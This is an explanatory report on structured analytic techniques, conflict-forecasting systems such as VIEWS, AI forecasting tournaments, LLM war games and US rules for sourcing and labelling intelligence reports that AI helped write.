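The table of evidence above is a simplified version of Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), a method developed by CIA veteran Richards Heuer. It is meant to stop analysts from only collecting support for their favourite explanation. The analyst lists the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, then marks each item as consistent with each hypothesis, inconsistent with it or not applicable. Items that fit every hypothesis have little value. The analyst favours the hypothesis with the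 least evidence against it, then checks whether the result depends on one or two doubtful items.

But counting conflicts can give the wrong answer. Suppose the analyst is deciding whether an army is preparing for an attack or an exercise. Tanks near the border, fuel convoys and cancelled leave are each twice as likely before an attack. But the army has also sent most of its ammunition back to storage, which is 20 times as likely during an exercise. Three of these facts conflict with an exercise and one conflicts with an attack, so by count the attack seems the better explanation. Multiplying the ratios gives 2 × 2 × 2 ÷ 20, or 0.4, which favors the exercise. If the analyst initially thought the two were equally likely, the chance of an attack is now about 29%. If the analyst initially put it at 10%, it is now about 4%.

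Some software weights the evidence, which helps with this problem. But the matrix still treats each row separately, so it can count related evidence more than once. The basic version also doesn't account for the base rate.

Experiments give little reason to think that ACH improves probability judgments. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared two groups of analysts on a task. One group had recently trained in ACH and used it, and the other was untrained. The ACH group's probabilities broke the rules of probability more and were marginally less accurate. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined how the 50 analysts in that experiment had used the information, and found that those using ACH were less likely to use relevant base rates. Both articles describe the same experiment,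 so their results are not independent.

A separate experiment, *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, also found no support for the claim that ACH improves probability judgments. Participants who used the method gave weight to evidence that did little to distinguish between the hypotheses, an error the method is meant to prevent.

These experiments tested whether people could assign probabilities to hypotheses they already had. In real cases, analysts also fail because they never consider the true explanation, and ACH might help with that. A matrix also gives colleagues something specific to challenge. Analysts can therefore reasonably use ACH to record their reasoning, but not to calculate the answer.

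### CISpaces, CREATE and REASON

Several research systems try to support more of the reasoning. Toniolo and colleagues built CISpaces with intelligence analysts from Britain and the United States. The analyst moves reports onto a screen and links them to the claims they support or contradict. Templates then prompt the analyst with questions. If a claim depends on a laboratory's test of the water in Kish, for example, one question is whether the laboratory has the relevant expertise.

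The software works out which claims can be true together. It also tracks where each report came from, which can change the result. In the Kish example, emergency crews may have spread the illness by using local water. Once the software rejects the report about the crews' water as out of date, a gas leak can still explain the explosion but not the illness, while the bomb can explain both.

To evaluate CISpaces, six expert analysts watched a 10-minute video of it and answered 35 multiple-choice and 17 open questions. Their answers were mostly favourable, but they did not use the tool, and nobody measured whether it led to more accurate conclusions. Toniolo and colleagues' claim that their methods "advance performance in intelligence analysis" therefore goes well beyond their evidence.

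One analyst expected building the diagrams to make the work take ten times as long. Another pointed out that analysts can mistake several versions of one report for separate pieces of information, a mistake CISpaces could help them notice. A current language model could draft the diagram from the reports, but the analyst would then have to check the links between its elements.

IARPA's CREATE programme, which ran from 2017 to February 2020, combined structured techniques with crowdsourcing. One of its platforms, the University of Melbourne's SWARM, let groups reason and draft reports together. According to IARPA, about 100 Australian researchers later used SWARM to compare ways of relaxing Covid-19 restrictions and finished their report in three weeks.

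*Improving analytic reasoning via crowdsourcing and structured analytic techniques* (2020) compared reports that groups of professional analysts wrote on the platform with reports they wrote using their organisations' normal methods. The platform reports scored 1.37 standard deviations higher on quality of reasoning. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average platform report was better reasoned than about 91% of the others.

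That is a large effect on the quality of the reasoning, but it doesn't show whether the conclusions were true. A well-reasoned report based on Curveball would still have been wrong. The comparison also can't separate the benefit of the platform's technique from the benefit of working in a group. Another CREATE team, Stromer-Galley, Rossini and colleagues (2018), found that a light structure worked better than a rigid one, which is a reason not to make analysts fill in every cell of a matrix.

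REASON, which IARPA announced in 2023, was designed to comment on an analyst's draft. IARPA's *REASON* compares it to a grammar checker for evidence and reasoning. According to HSToday, the programme counts reasoning as weak if it contains logical flaws or fails to support the judgment. DefenseScoop's *IARPA to develop novel AI that automatically generates tips* reported that the programme manager, Steven Rieber, had noticed that busy analysts often lacked time for structured techniques. In his example, an analyst presses a button, learns of a report that contradicts the draft, and lowers the confidence level.

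IARPA planned phases of 24 and 18 months, with independent tests of whether the systems improved reports. Its public descriptions include no results from those tests. Rieber said at the start that such technology did not yet exist, but general-purpose language models can now do the task in his example.

### Can language models explain events?

Language models are already useful for proposing explanations and finding evidence against them. An analyst can give a model a draft and the reports behind it, then ask which explanations are missing and which reports contradict the conclusion. The model can check every report against every explanation, which people rarely have time to do.

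*GroundWork* (2026) describes a system for comparing two opposed judgments. In its intelligence example, an analyst wrote two five-year forecasts about dependence on China for magnets. The system found relevant evidence and marked how each item related to each forecast. Much of the evidence described problems that both forecasts shared, so it favoured neither. Choosing between them depended mainly on how fast other countries could expand processing and manufacturing, so the analyst can investigate that next. This single demonstration does not show how often the system marks evidence correctly.

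Researchers also use structured techniques as instructions for models. *Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark for proposing hypotheses, includes ACH, devil's advocacy and a "premortem", in which the model is told to assume that the leading hypothesis is wrong and look for misread or missing evidence and overlooked factors. The evaluation compares two full sets of hypotheses, and a set can win because it reads better. An agency should therefore also check how often its own lists of hypotheses included the explanation that later proved right.

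Researchers can more easily test whether a model finds flaws, because they can plant the flaws themselves. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026) describes removing assumptions, points of comparison and words such as "because" from cyber-security reports, so that the conclusions looked firm but lacked support. The researchers' system, MESSALA, gave low scores to reports with too little justification. An agency could run the same test on its old reports, and include some sound ones to count false alarms.

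Critics often object that language models only produce plausible stories. *A Survey on Hypothesis Generation for Scientific Discovery* (2025) described the use of these models in science as still at an early stage, with problems such as factual errors. Models have improved greatly since then, but their success in mathematics does not answer the objection, because no proof checker can test an explanation of a foreign army's movements.

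A model can write equally convincing cases that a strike on a depot poisoned people in Khan Shaykhun and that the explosion was staged, so its fluency is not evidence for either. This matters much less when the model is only proposing explanations. An analyst can work out what evidence to expect if each explanation is true, and check for it, whether the explanation came from a model, a colleague or an enemy.

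How the model uses evidence matters more when it judges which explanation is right. An agency can test this by changing one important fact. For example, it could disguise the names in the Khan Shaykhun file and make a second copy in which the first victims fall ill at 12:30 instead of 6:45, with the videos and hospital records changed to match. The struck-depot explanation should then become much more likely. If the model's ranking hardly changes, the model is not using the evidence properly. Changing the order of the reports should not affect the ranking.

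Disguising the names may not be enough, because the inspectors' conclusions are probably in current models' training data. A fairer test would use events from after training ended, or events whose causes only the testers know. An agency could use its own army's movements, since the staff know why each unit moved and can give analysts and models only the images and intercepts that a foreign agency might have collected. The testers could then score explanations as well as descriptions, though the task would still be easier than explaining the moves of a government that is trying to deceive the agency.

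## Forecasting what happens next and saying how sure one is

An analyst may be fairly sure why the neighbouring army moved but not know whether it will attack. The minister will want to know how likely an attack is in the coming month. Software can now produce a probability for almost any such question within minutes. A warning cell, the team that watches for attacks, coups and other crises, has to decide how to use that number.

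### Three uses for a machine forecast

One use of a statistical model is to give analysts a starting rate. Suppose a model fitted to past border crises gives a 4% chance of an attack within 30 days, or odds of 1 to 24. The analysts also have an intercepted message about cancelled leave, which they think is five times as likely if an attack is coming as if one isn't. That raises the odds to 5 to 24, or about 17%. Analysts who had spent a week reading about tanks might have started at 50% instead, and the same message would have taken them to about 83%.

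This works only for evidence the model lacks, so analysts need a list of the model's inputs and the date of its latest data.

A machine forecast can also alert analysts to something they have missed. The analysts write down their own estimate first, then compare it with the model's. It's better to compare odds than percentage points, because a rise from 1% to 4% is only three points but roughly quadruples the risk. Suppose the analysts say 3% and the model gives 12%. The model's forecast may reflect a rise in clashes that none of the analysts had read about. Or the analysts may know of a secret truce, or the data feed may have counted one clash twice. Only the unread clashes are a reason to raise the estimate, so it's better to look for the cause of the gap than to simply average the two numbers.

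Analysts can also use the forecast to choose what to watch, by changing one input at a time and seeing how much the result changes. If 50 more deaths in the border district would raise the forecast from 12% to 30%, and a jump in grain prices would barely change it, they have reason to give the district more satellite time. Iacus, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)*, ran a similar analysis on a conflict model they had built. Recent fighting and its spread from nearby areas contributed most to the model's forecasts, while slow-changing conditions added little over short periods. WRI's *Conflict Forecast* (2024), which describes another public warning tool, cautions users against reading such inputs as causes of war.

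### How VIEWS makes its forecasts

The best-known public system is VIEWS, the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System, which Uppsala University runs with the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). Every month it forecasts how many people will die in state-based conflict, meaning fighting in which at least one side is a government. According to PRIO, the forecasts run from 1 to 36 months ahead. They cover whole countries and, in Africa and the Middle East, squares of 55 by 55 kilometres. VIEWS also gives the probability that deaths will pass certain thresholds.

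In outline, a system of this kind works as follows:

1. Researchers collect monthly death counts, along with data on the economy, climate, geography and political institutions.
2. For each past month, they pair what was known at the time with the deaths that followed one month later, two months later and so on.
3. They fit several models to these pairs and test them on later months that the models have not seen.
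4. They combine the models into an ensemble, which usually does better than most of its members.
5. They feed in the newest data and publish the result.

VIEWS is fairly good at predicting where existing wars will be worst. PRIO (2025) reported that it correctly predicted seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six of the ten in 2023. But wars tend to last, so copying the previous year's list would also get many of the countries right.

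The totals are harder to forecast. In late 2025 VIEWS forecast 28,300 battle deaths in Ukraine for 2026, although the count for 2025 had already reached 59,600. PRIO acknowledges that the forecasts tend to be conservative. This is partly because the published number is an average over different possible futures. If a war is equally likely to continue, with 56,000 deaths, or to stop at once, the average is 28,000, which is wrong in both cases. Hegre, Vesco and Colaresi (2025), in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge*, therefore argue for forecasting a range of outcomes with a probability for each, so that policymakers can also see the small chance of a catastrophe. For the challenge, teams from 13 institutions submitted such forecasts for July 2024 to June 2025 before the events happened.

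### Why new wars are harder to forecast

New conflicts are hard to forecast because the strongest predictor, recent fighting, is of little help in a country that has had none. There are also few past outbreaks to learn from, and some future ones depend on a decision that one leader has not yet made. The VIEWS team has worked on this problem for years, and Hegre (2020) describes a revision of its system meant partly to improve these forecasts.

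Outbreaks are also rare, which lowers precision just as it did for the rocket launchers. Suppose 100 countries are at peace and two of them will see a war break out within the year. If a model had 80% recall and a 5% false alarm rate, only about one in four of its warnings would be right. WRI reports that half of its tool's conflict predictions are false positives. The tool covers continuing conflicts as well as new ones, so its warnings of new conflicts are probably wrong more than half the time.

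A sudden jump in a forecast may also come after the event. In late 2025, VIEWS more than doubled its 2026 forecast for Sudan within a month. El Fasher had fallen in October, so the increase probably reflected a massacre that had already happened.

Iacus and colleagues report the most detailed recent scores, comparing VIEWS with their own model over the 12 months from August 2024. They used the root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared error), in deaths per country per month.

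| Months ahead | VIEWS | The rival model, DynAttn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 282 | 105 |
| 3 | 726 | 175 |
| 6 | 396 | 249 |
| 10 | 248 | 154 |
| 12 | 505 | 278 |

VIEWS probably looks worse here than it is. Iacus and colleagues counted all organised violence, including fighting between armed groups and attacks on civilians, while the published VIEWS forecasts cover only state-based conflict. Mexico had about 10,000 deaths in the test period, most of them presumably from cartel violence outside the scope of those forecasts.

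The errors do not grow steadily with distance because each row is based on a single calendar month, which one war can dominate. VIEWS would score 282 if its forecast for one country were off by about 3,900 deaths and its forecasts for the other 190 were exactly right. If it also missed an outbreak that killed 100 people in a peaceful country, the score would rise by only about 0.1. The table is therefore almost useless for judging how well either model predicts new wars.

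The British, German and Canadian governments use VIEWS for internal planning, according to PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), but for political reasons the researchers rarely learn how. An exception is a project with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, which is trying to build the forecasts into a fixed procedure for releasing money before a food crisis.

### Scoring a forecaster

Forecasters who give probabilities need a different measure, and the usual one is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question it is the squared distance between the probability and the result, with 1 for "it happened" and 0 for "it didn't":

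Brier score = (probability − result)²

Zero is perfect, and 1 is the worst possible score. Suppose that two analysts answer three questions about the neighbouring country.

| Question | Result | Analyst A | A's score | Analyst B | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will its army cross the border this month? | No | 10% | 0.010 | 2% | 0.000 |
| Will parliament extend conscription? | Yes | 70% | 0.090 | 95% | 0.003 |
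| Will the trade talks resume? | Yes | 60% | 0.160 | 20% | 0.640 |
| Average | | | 0.087 | | 0.214 |

B was closer on two of the three questions but has the worse average, because squaring the errors makes a confident mistake count heavily. B did only slightly better than someone who answered 50% every time, who would score 0.25. Three questions are far too few to conclude that A is the better forecaster.

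The score also rewards analysts for reporting the probability they believe. An analyst who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 by forecasting 70%, and a worse score of 0.30 by forecasting 100%.

The Brier score is much worse at showing whether a warning was useful. In the example of 100 peaceful countries, two of which later go to war, a forecaster who gives every country a 2% chance of war scores 0.0196. Another, who gives 20% to ten countries, including those two, and 0% to the rest, scores 0.016. The scores are close, but the cell can use only the second forecast to decide where to look.

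### How AI compares with people

AI forecasters have improved quickly. Metaculus, a forecasting site, runs tournaments in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI bots answer the same questions. Most bots search the news, give what they find to one or more language models, and combine the models' answers. The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability the bots gave the actual outcome to the probability the professionals gave it. A negative score means the professionals did better. The scores below are from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), and the third column converts them into rough ratios.

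| Tournament | Bots' average score | Bots' probability for the true outcome, as a share of the professionals' | Clear win for people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 89% | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 91% | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 84% | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | 82% | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 99% | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 99.7% | No |

If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the summer one about 94% of the time. The best individual professionals still have an edge, since four of the ten beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots to the team did not help, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

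Metaculus found that people did better than the bots on 64% of the spring questions, but many of the bots' wins were by wider margins, so the average makes the result look more even than it was.

Other contests have had similar results. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that AI systems came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026. On ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasters, several systems probably now match superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* makes that comparison by extrapolating from human forecasts last collected in 2024, so the Metaculus tournaments are better evidence.

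Speed is another advantage. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, estimates that a model can do a week of a person's research in half an hour. With a model, a warning cell could update hundreds of forecasts every morning, which no human team could do alone.

### IARPA's trial of people with machines

Before language models could forecast well, IARPA tested whether simpler models could help people forecast. Its Hybrid Forecasting Competition ran a trial from April to November 2019 with 1,085 participants and 398 questions. Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues entered a system called SAGE, which they describe in *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024). SAGE showed one group of forecasters charts of past data, and showed a second group the charts and a statistical model's forecast. A third group could also adjust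 the model. A separate control group had neither charts nor models.

The best SAGE forecast had a Brier score of 0.3065, about 10% better than the best control forecast's 0.3398. These scores add up the errors on every possible answer, so they run from 0 to 2 and cannot be compared with the scores of analysts A and B.

The machine forecasts probably don't explain all of that gain. Adding them to the combined answers accounted for only about 3% of it, while a better formula for combining human forecasts accounted for almost a third. Most of the rest appeared when the SAGE participants' forecasts were included. Some of those participants had seen a model's forecast, which may have helped, but the winning entry also pooled them with the control group, so it drew on about twice as many people as its rival.

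In one trial, seeing a model's forecast helped skilled forecasters but not average ones. Participants rarely used the controls for adjusting the model, which the designers had included to reduce algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is more accurate. The models mostly extended a trend in a single series of numbers, such as an exchange rate, so the trial is weak evidence about how analysts would use a language model that can produce arguments for its forecast.

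### Why tournament questions differ from the minister's

Typical Metaculus questions in spring 2026 were how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by a certain date. The evidence is public, the answer is known within months, and written rules determine which answer counts as correct. Neither company is using decoys to mislead the forecasters, as a military opponent might.

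The minister's question has few of these features. Some of the best evidence is secret, so a public bot cannot use it, and some may have been planted to mislead the analysts. "Attack" could mean an invasion, a raid or a cyberattack, and the staff must pick a definition before anyone can score the forecast. The forecast can also change the outcome. Suppose the analysts say 40%, the minister mobilises and the neighbour backs down. The record will show a 40% forecast for an attack that did not happen, and nobody can tell whether the warning was a false alarm or helped prevent the attack.

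Habits that work well in a forecasting tournament may also serve a warning cell poorly. Metaculus tells its bots to put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. That advice is sound on average, but ministers fund warning cells mainly to catch sudden changes.

Ministers also ask conditional questions, such as whether a neighbour will attack if their own country mobilises. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reported in November 2026 that AI systems had done significantly worse on conditional questions in a test about a year earlier. Specialists thought AI had not yet caught up with the best human forecasters on such questions. Even a correct conditional forecast does not show whether mobilising would cause an attack, because states tend to mobilise when they already feel threatened.

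An agency can find out how much of the tournament performance carries over to its own work by testing analysts and the model on several hundred questions from its files, all from after the model's training ended. The test would run inside a secure network, using only the reports available at the time of each question.

### Probability and confidence

"There is a 20% chance of an attack" states how likely an attack is, while analytic confidence is how well the evidence supports that estimate. Suppose 20 of 100 similar crises ended in an attack. One more crisis ending in an attack would move the rate from 20% to 21%. If the record holds only ten crises, two of which ended in an attack, the rate is also 20%, but one more would move it to 27%. Analysts should therefore have more confidence in the 20% estimate when it is based on 100 crises than when it is based on ten.

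Agencies express probability in fixed phrases because readers attach very different numbers to a word like "likely". The American scale, in ODNI's ICD 203, has seven steps and NATO's has five, and their probability ranges do not match.

| Probability | American wording | NATO wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Highly unlikely |
| 5–10% | Very unlikely | Highly unlikely |
| 10–20% | Very unlikely | Unlikely |
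| 20–40% | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| 40–45% | Unlikely | Even chance |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Even chance |
| 55–60% | Likely | Even chance |
| 60–80% | Likely | Likely |
| 80–90% | Very likely | Likely |
| 90–95% | Very likely | Highly likely |
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Highly likely |

A 12% chance of attack is "very unlikely" in the terms U.S. intelligence uses and "unlikely" in NATO's. An analyst who passes on the word without the number may change the meaning of the forecast.

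Confidence has its own scale, usually low, moderate and high. In the version Nitzl and colleagues gave their soldiers, high confidence requires good information from several kinds of collection and a clear judgment. Moderate confidence is for evidence that is open to several interpretations, or plausible but uncorroborated. Fragmentary information supports only low confidence. ICD 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers may merge the two when they see a sentence like "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely".

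When a language model answers "I am 90% sure", the number might be the chance of the event or the chance that the model's reasoning is right. Before using it as a probability, an agency should check it against outcomes. If only 78 of 100 past events that the model put at 90% happened, the analyst should treat its "90%" as about 78%, which is "likely" rather than "very likely" on the American intelligence scale. Telling the Future notes that AI forecasters are sometimes too confident. The correction holds only for questions like those in the check, so a model that is well calibrated on elections may be poorly calibrated on coups.

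No such correction turns a model's probability into a confidence level. A model can give a probability of 90% based on five reports that all come from a single informant, such as Curveball. Confidence depends on who the sources are, whether they are independent and what information is missing, and some of that may be in files the model was never given. The analyst has to judge confidence separately, and can reasonably report a well-calibrated machine probability with low confidence.

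### War games with language models

Sometimes a warning cell wants to know how a crisis might unfold, and not how likely it is. Snow Globe, a system from In-Q-Tel, a technology investor that works with American intelligence agencies, uses language models to play open-ended war games. The players can do anything they can describe in words and need not pick from a menu of moves. Hogan and Brennen (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, explain how a round works:

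1. Each player, a person or a language model with a written persona, reads the history of the game so far.
2. Each player writes down what they would do, without seeing the others' plans.
3. A moderator, also a person or a model, weaves the plans into an account of what happens next.
4. That account joins the history, and the next round begins.

The moderator's instructions include the sentence "Include unexpected consequences", so that riots and accidents can happen without anyone ordering them. Hogan and Brennen point out that the game depends on hallucination. It benefits from invented details that would ruin a summary of intercepts.

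The test case was a dispute over a province between two fictional countries, Azuristan and Crimsonia. The researchers ran the game 20 times for each combination of leaders. Armed conflict broke out in one run when both leaders were doves, in four when Azuristan had a dove and Crimsonia a hawk, and in 14 when both were hawks.

The CIA's digital innovation directorate has since worked with In-Q-Tel on games in which people play alongside or against simulated personas. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) presents these games as a way to study how people and AI work together. An analyst could, for instance, play the neighbour's president against a model playing the minister, and discover that a move the minister considers defensive looks like preparation for an attack.

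Fourteen wars in 20 games is a 70% rate of war in the simulation, not a 70% chance of real war. With so few games, the simulation's underlying rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. More games would narrow that range only for the setup being tested, and a different model, persona or instruction could give another rate. Hogan and Brennen caution against putting much trust in the raw probabilities. To forecast a real war, the analysts would also need the chance that each leader is a hawk, and evidence that real hawks behave like simulated ones.

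A vivid scenario also tends to feel more likely than it is, because each added detail makes the story more convincing even as it lowers the probability. Suppose that in one game the neighbour blockades a port, a ferry sinks in the confusion, and war follows. If the chance of the blockade is 30%, the chance of the sinking after a blockade is 10%, and the chance of war after both is 50%, then the chance of all three is 1.5%.

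That game can still be useful to the cell if nobody had thought about the port. The analysts can add a question to their list, such as whether the neighbour will stop a foreign ship within 30 days, forecast it in the ordinary way, and ask the collection manager to watch the harbour.

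## Writing, sourcing and labelling a report that a machine helped to write

Once the analysts have an explanation and a forecast, a language model can draft the minister's report in under a minute. It takes longer to show the minister what evidence supports each judgment and what the software contributed.

### What a finished report must show

The American rules on this are public and fairly detailed. They grew out of a faulty 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, after which Congress passed a 2004 law that led to ICD 203, according to *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024), which a government analyst wrote while on a fellowship at Harvard.

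ODNI's *ICD 203, Analytic Standards* (2015) sets five standards. Analysis must be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and informed by all available sources, and it must follow nine rules of tradecraft. These rules mostly concern what the reader sees. For example, a report must give its main message first, separate what the sources reported from what the analyst assumes or concludes, and explain any change from the agency's earlier judgments. Analysts may not avoid a difficult judgment just to lower the risk of being wrong.

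ODNI's sourcing directive, *ICD 206*, requires sourcing information, with some exceptions, in every version of a report that leaves the agency. Citations identify the individual reports behind a statement. Source descriptors cover things like an informant's access and possible motives. A source summary statement assesses the evidence as a whole and names the most important sources. The directive also tells analysts to avoid exhaustive lists, which is useful when software has searched 10,000 reports.

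In December 2024 ODNI added a standard for citing public and commercial material, including AI services, Federal News Network reported. According to Pangea Research's *Sourcing for OSINT*, a full assessment needs citations that describe each source's quality, while a daily media summary only has to identify each item's source.

Babel Street's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT with New Standard*, a software vendor's guide, gives a sample citation for AI-generated text. The citation names the platform and quotes the prompt, which asks for a report on Beijing with citations from National Geographic. This shows how the analyst got the text, but not whether its statements about Beijing are true. It would be better for the analyst to open the magazine's articles and cite those as the sources, treating the model as part of the method.

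### Which rules a language model can follow

McMahon worked out what a generative AI tool would have to do to meet two of the nine rules, those on separating facts from judgments and on considering alternatives. In his example, a surveillance team watches a suspected spy drive through red lights and the wrong way down a one-way street. The tool should report those details, not just write that the suspect "drove evasively". It may then suggest that the suspect was trying to shake off the team, if it cites a source on what evasive driving looks like. If a later report shows that someone else was driving, the tool should revise its conclusion.

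These are criteria for a test, and McMahon reports no scores. SCSP's *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024) found that wary managers had banned generative AI or limited it to narrow uses such as summarising documents. Current models can do most of what McMahon asked if the agency connects them to its archive, but not reliably enough to go unchecked. The table applies all nine rules to the border case.

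| What the report must do | What a current model can do | What a person still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the quality of its sources | Copy each source's description from the file and flag claims that have none | Judge an informant whose file the model cannot open |
| Explain uncertainty | Catch a probability and a confidence level in the same sentence | Set the confidence level |
| Separate information, assumptions and judgments | Label each sentence and link it to a report | Look for assumptions that nobody wrote down |
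| Assess alternatives | Draft several, with the evidence for and against each | Decide which ones are plausible enough to include |
| Address what the reader needs | Adapt the draft to a written request | Find out what the minister is about to decide |
| Argue clearly and logically | Draft the argument and point out gaps | Check that the cited reports support each step |
| Explain any change of judgment | Compare the draft with earlier reports | Give the actual reason for the change |
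| Be accurate | Check the draft against the available reports | Compare the judgment with later events |
| Use visual material where it helps | Draw a map or chart | Check the places and numbers |

Replacing the language model complicates the rule on explaining changes. Suppose the agency rated an attack "unlikely" in its October report and "likely" in November's, and replaced its model in between. The change may come from the new model rather than anything the neighbour's army did. The staff can check by running October's evidence through the new model. If the result is also "likely", they should not tell the minister in the November report that the threat has grown.

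A model is also unreliable at checking whether it has used all available sources. If the decisive intercept is in a restricted file that the model cannot access, its draft can still look complete. An analyst may also lack access, but often knows that the file exists and whom to ask.

A more basic objection is that AI cannot yet explain its decisions and reasoning. Amy McAuliffe, a professor at Notre Dame, raised it at a University of Virginia conference in April 2026, according to NSDPI's *Expert Panel Scrutinizes the Tradecraft Implications of AI* (2026). But ICD 203's rule on argument requires only that relevant information and coherent reasoning support the judgment, not that the report truly record how the author reached it. A reader can check that support without knowing what happened inside the model. The objection is stronger under the standard of objectivity, which requires analysts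 to be aware of their own assumptions and reasoning. A person has to take responsibility for meeting that standard.

Models may be more useful for checking drafts than for writing them, and the CIA plans to use its AI coworkers for both. A model can quickly find a missing citation, for example. ICD 203 already requires each agency to evaluate its reports against the standards, so agencies should have graded reports to test a checker on.

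Political independence is much harder to check automatically. An internal CIA review led by Ellis found that 19 of the agency's reports lacked it, and the CIA retracted or revised them. Those reports had presumably passed the agency's own review when they first came out. If so, two groups of reviewers applied the same standard and reached opposite results, and a model trained on either group's decisions would learn to repeat that group's judgments.

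### A source line that records the machine's part

Suppose the first draft of the minister's report contains this judgment:

> AI analysis of 1,240 reports indicates with high confidence that the army is unlikely to attack this month. (Source: AI summary, 12 November.)

The sentence breaks ICD 203 by combining a confidence level with a probability. It also cites a summary as if it were evidence, and the figure of 1,240 makes the evidence look much stronger than it is, since most of those reports may be irrelevant. A better version would be:

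> The army is unlikely to attack this month. Its movements near the border are likely part of the annual exercise. Two intercepted calls, from 3 and 5 November, mention the exercise, and satellite images from 6 and 9 November show ammunition going back to storage. We have only moderate confidence in this judgment because both calls came from the same unit. A language model found the calls and translated them, and a linguist checked only the first translation. An analyst interpreted the images, listed possible explanations before seeing the model's list, and wrote the judgment.

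The minister's staff can now see that nobody checked the second translation, and they can ask for a check before the minister relies on it. The line leaves out the model's grammar corrections because a mistake in them would probably not affect the judgment.

### The CIA's report and the machine-made maps

Accounts of the CIA's first AI-generated report disagree on how much people were involved. Defense One reported that the agency had used AI to generate a report, which doesn't rule out that a person picked the subject or edited the text. Semafor wrote that there was no human involvement. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, citing Politico, called the report "fully autonomous". None of the three quotes Ellis on this point.

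They also leave out the report's subject, the model, the sources, whether anyone reviewed the report, and who read it. "Intelligence report" could mean an assessment of a foreign leader's plans or a digest of foreign broadcasts, which would be much easier to automate. The announcement is good evidence that the CIA is willing to let software write a report, but almost no evidence of how well software does all-source analysis.

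In June 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which produces intelligence from satellite images and maps, said that its products made entirely by machine now carried a border with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence), according to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*. He said that military commanders, the defence secretary and the president needed to know when no person had touched a product, so that they could ask further questions.

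The label also shows whether a machine interpreted the image or only sent the product out. This is useful because the two steps fail differently. Software that interprets an image of an airfield may miscount the aircraft, while software that only distributes an analyst's count may send it too late or to the wrong people. Another program fills in the label from information in the product, so labelling takes analysts no extra time.

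NGA would not release the template or its full wording. Breaking Defense gives no figures for how many such products the agency makes or how often they are wrong, and does not describe their contents. The products are probably descriptions, such as a count of ships in a harbour, which a second image can confirm or correct. Whitworth still wanted people to double-check the model in areas such as warning, targeting and navigation safety. His label is therefore weak support for using machines to write explanations or forecasts, which are much harder to check.

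### Rules on reports that only a machine wrote

The clearest American rule on reports written with AI came from the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). Agencies could not produce and distribute intelligence analysis based solely on AI outputs unless it carried a warning that made this clear to readers. The rule did not cover reports with a substantial human contribution, and it did not define how much a person had to contribute before the warning became unnecessary.

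The framework also presumed that using AI as the only means of producing finished intelligence was "high impact". Agencies had 180 days, until April 2025, to start following extra safeguards for such uses. These included a written risk assessment, a test in realistic conditions and, where practicable, an evaluation by someone who had not helped develop the system. Agencies could waive some of the safeguards.

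The warning requirement has almost certainly lapsed. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded NSM-25, the memorandum behind the framework, "and associated guidance". It does not name the framework, but according to its own text, the framework fulfils a requirement of NSM-25. The privacy campaign group EPIC criticises the loss of these protections in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*. The intelligence agencies' undated *SI Ethics* page lists the framework, renamed with "SI" for "super intelligence" in place of "AI", but the listing does not show that the framework is still in force.

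The new memorandum does not itself require a label on AI-written reports. It ordered a replacement policy on AI in national security systems within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and required agencies to update their own rules afterwards. It is unclear whether that policy exists yet or covers AI-only reports.

Ellis disclosed the CIA's report in April 2026, before the change, so the framework still applied. If the report was analysis that went to readers, it should have carried the warning. If it was also finished intelligence produced after April 2025, the CIA should have completed the extra safeguards or waived them. The agency has not said which of these steps it took, if any.

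A broader rule, ODNI's *ICD 505, Artificial Intelligence* (2025), may still be in force. It was signed in the last days of the Biden administration and later amended. It directs agencies to tell recipients, for instance with a watermark, when AI has produced or "substantially influenced" the data they receive. This would cover many reports that a person wrote with a model's help. The directive also makes people responsible for analysis that draws on AI and requires that they be able to reject the AI's findings.

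But ICD 505 lets an agency leave out the notice for operational or security reasons, or to protect its sources and methods. Most of the directive does not apply to free public AI tools that an agency uses unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else, although the 2024 citation standard may cover these. ICD 505 cites NSM-25 and directs agencies to adopt the framework's restrictions, so ODNI will probably have to revise the directive. NSPM-11 does not mention ICD 505, however, so the duty to inform recipients should stand until ODNI changes that duty.

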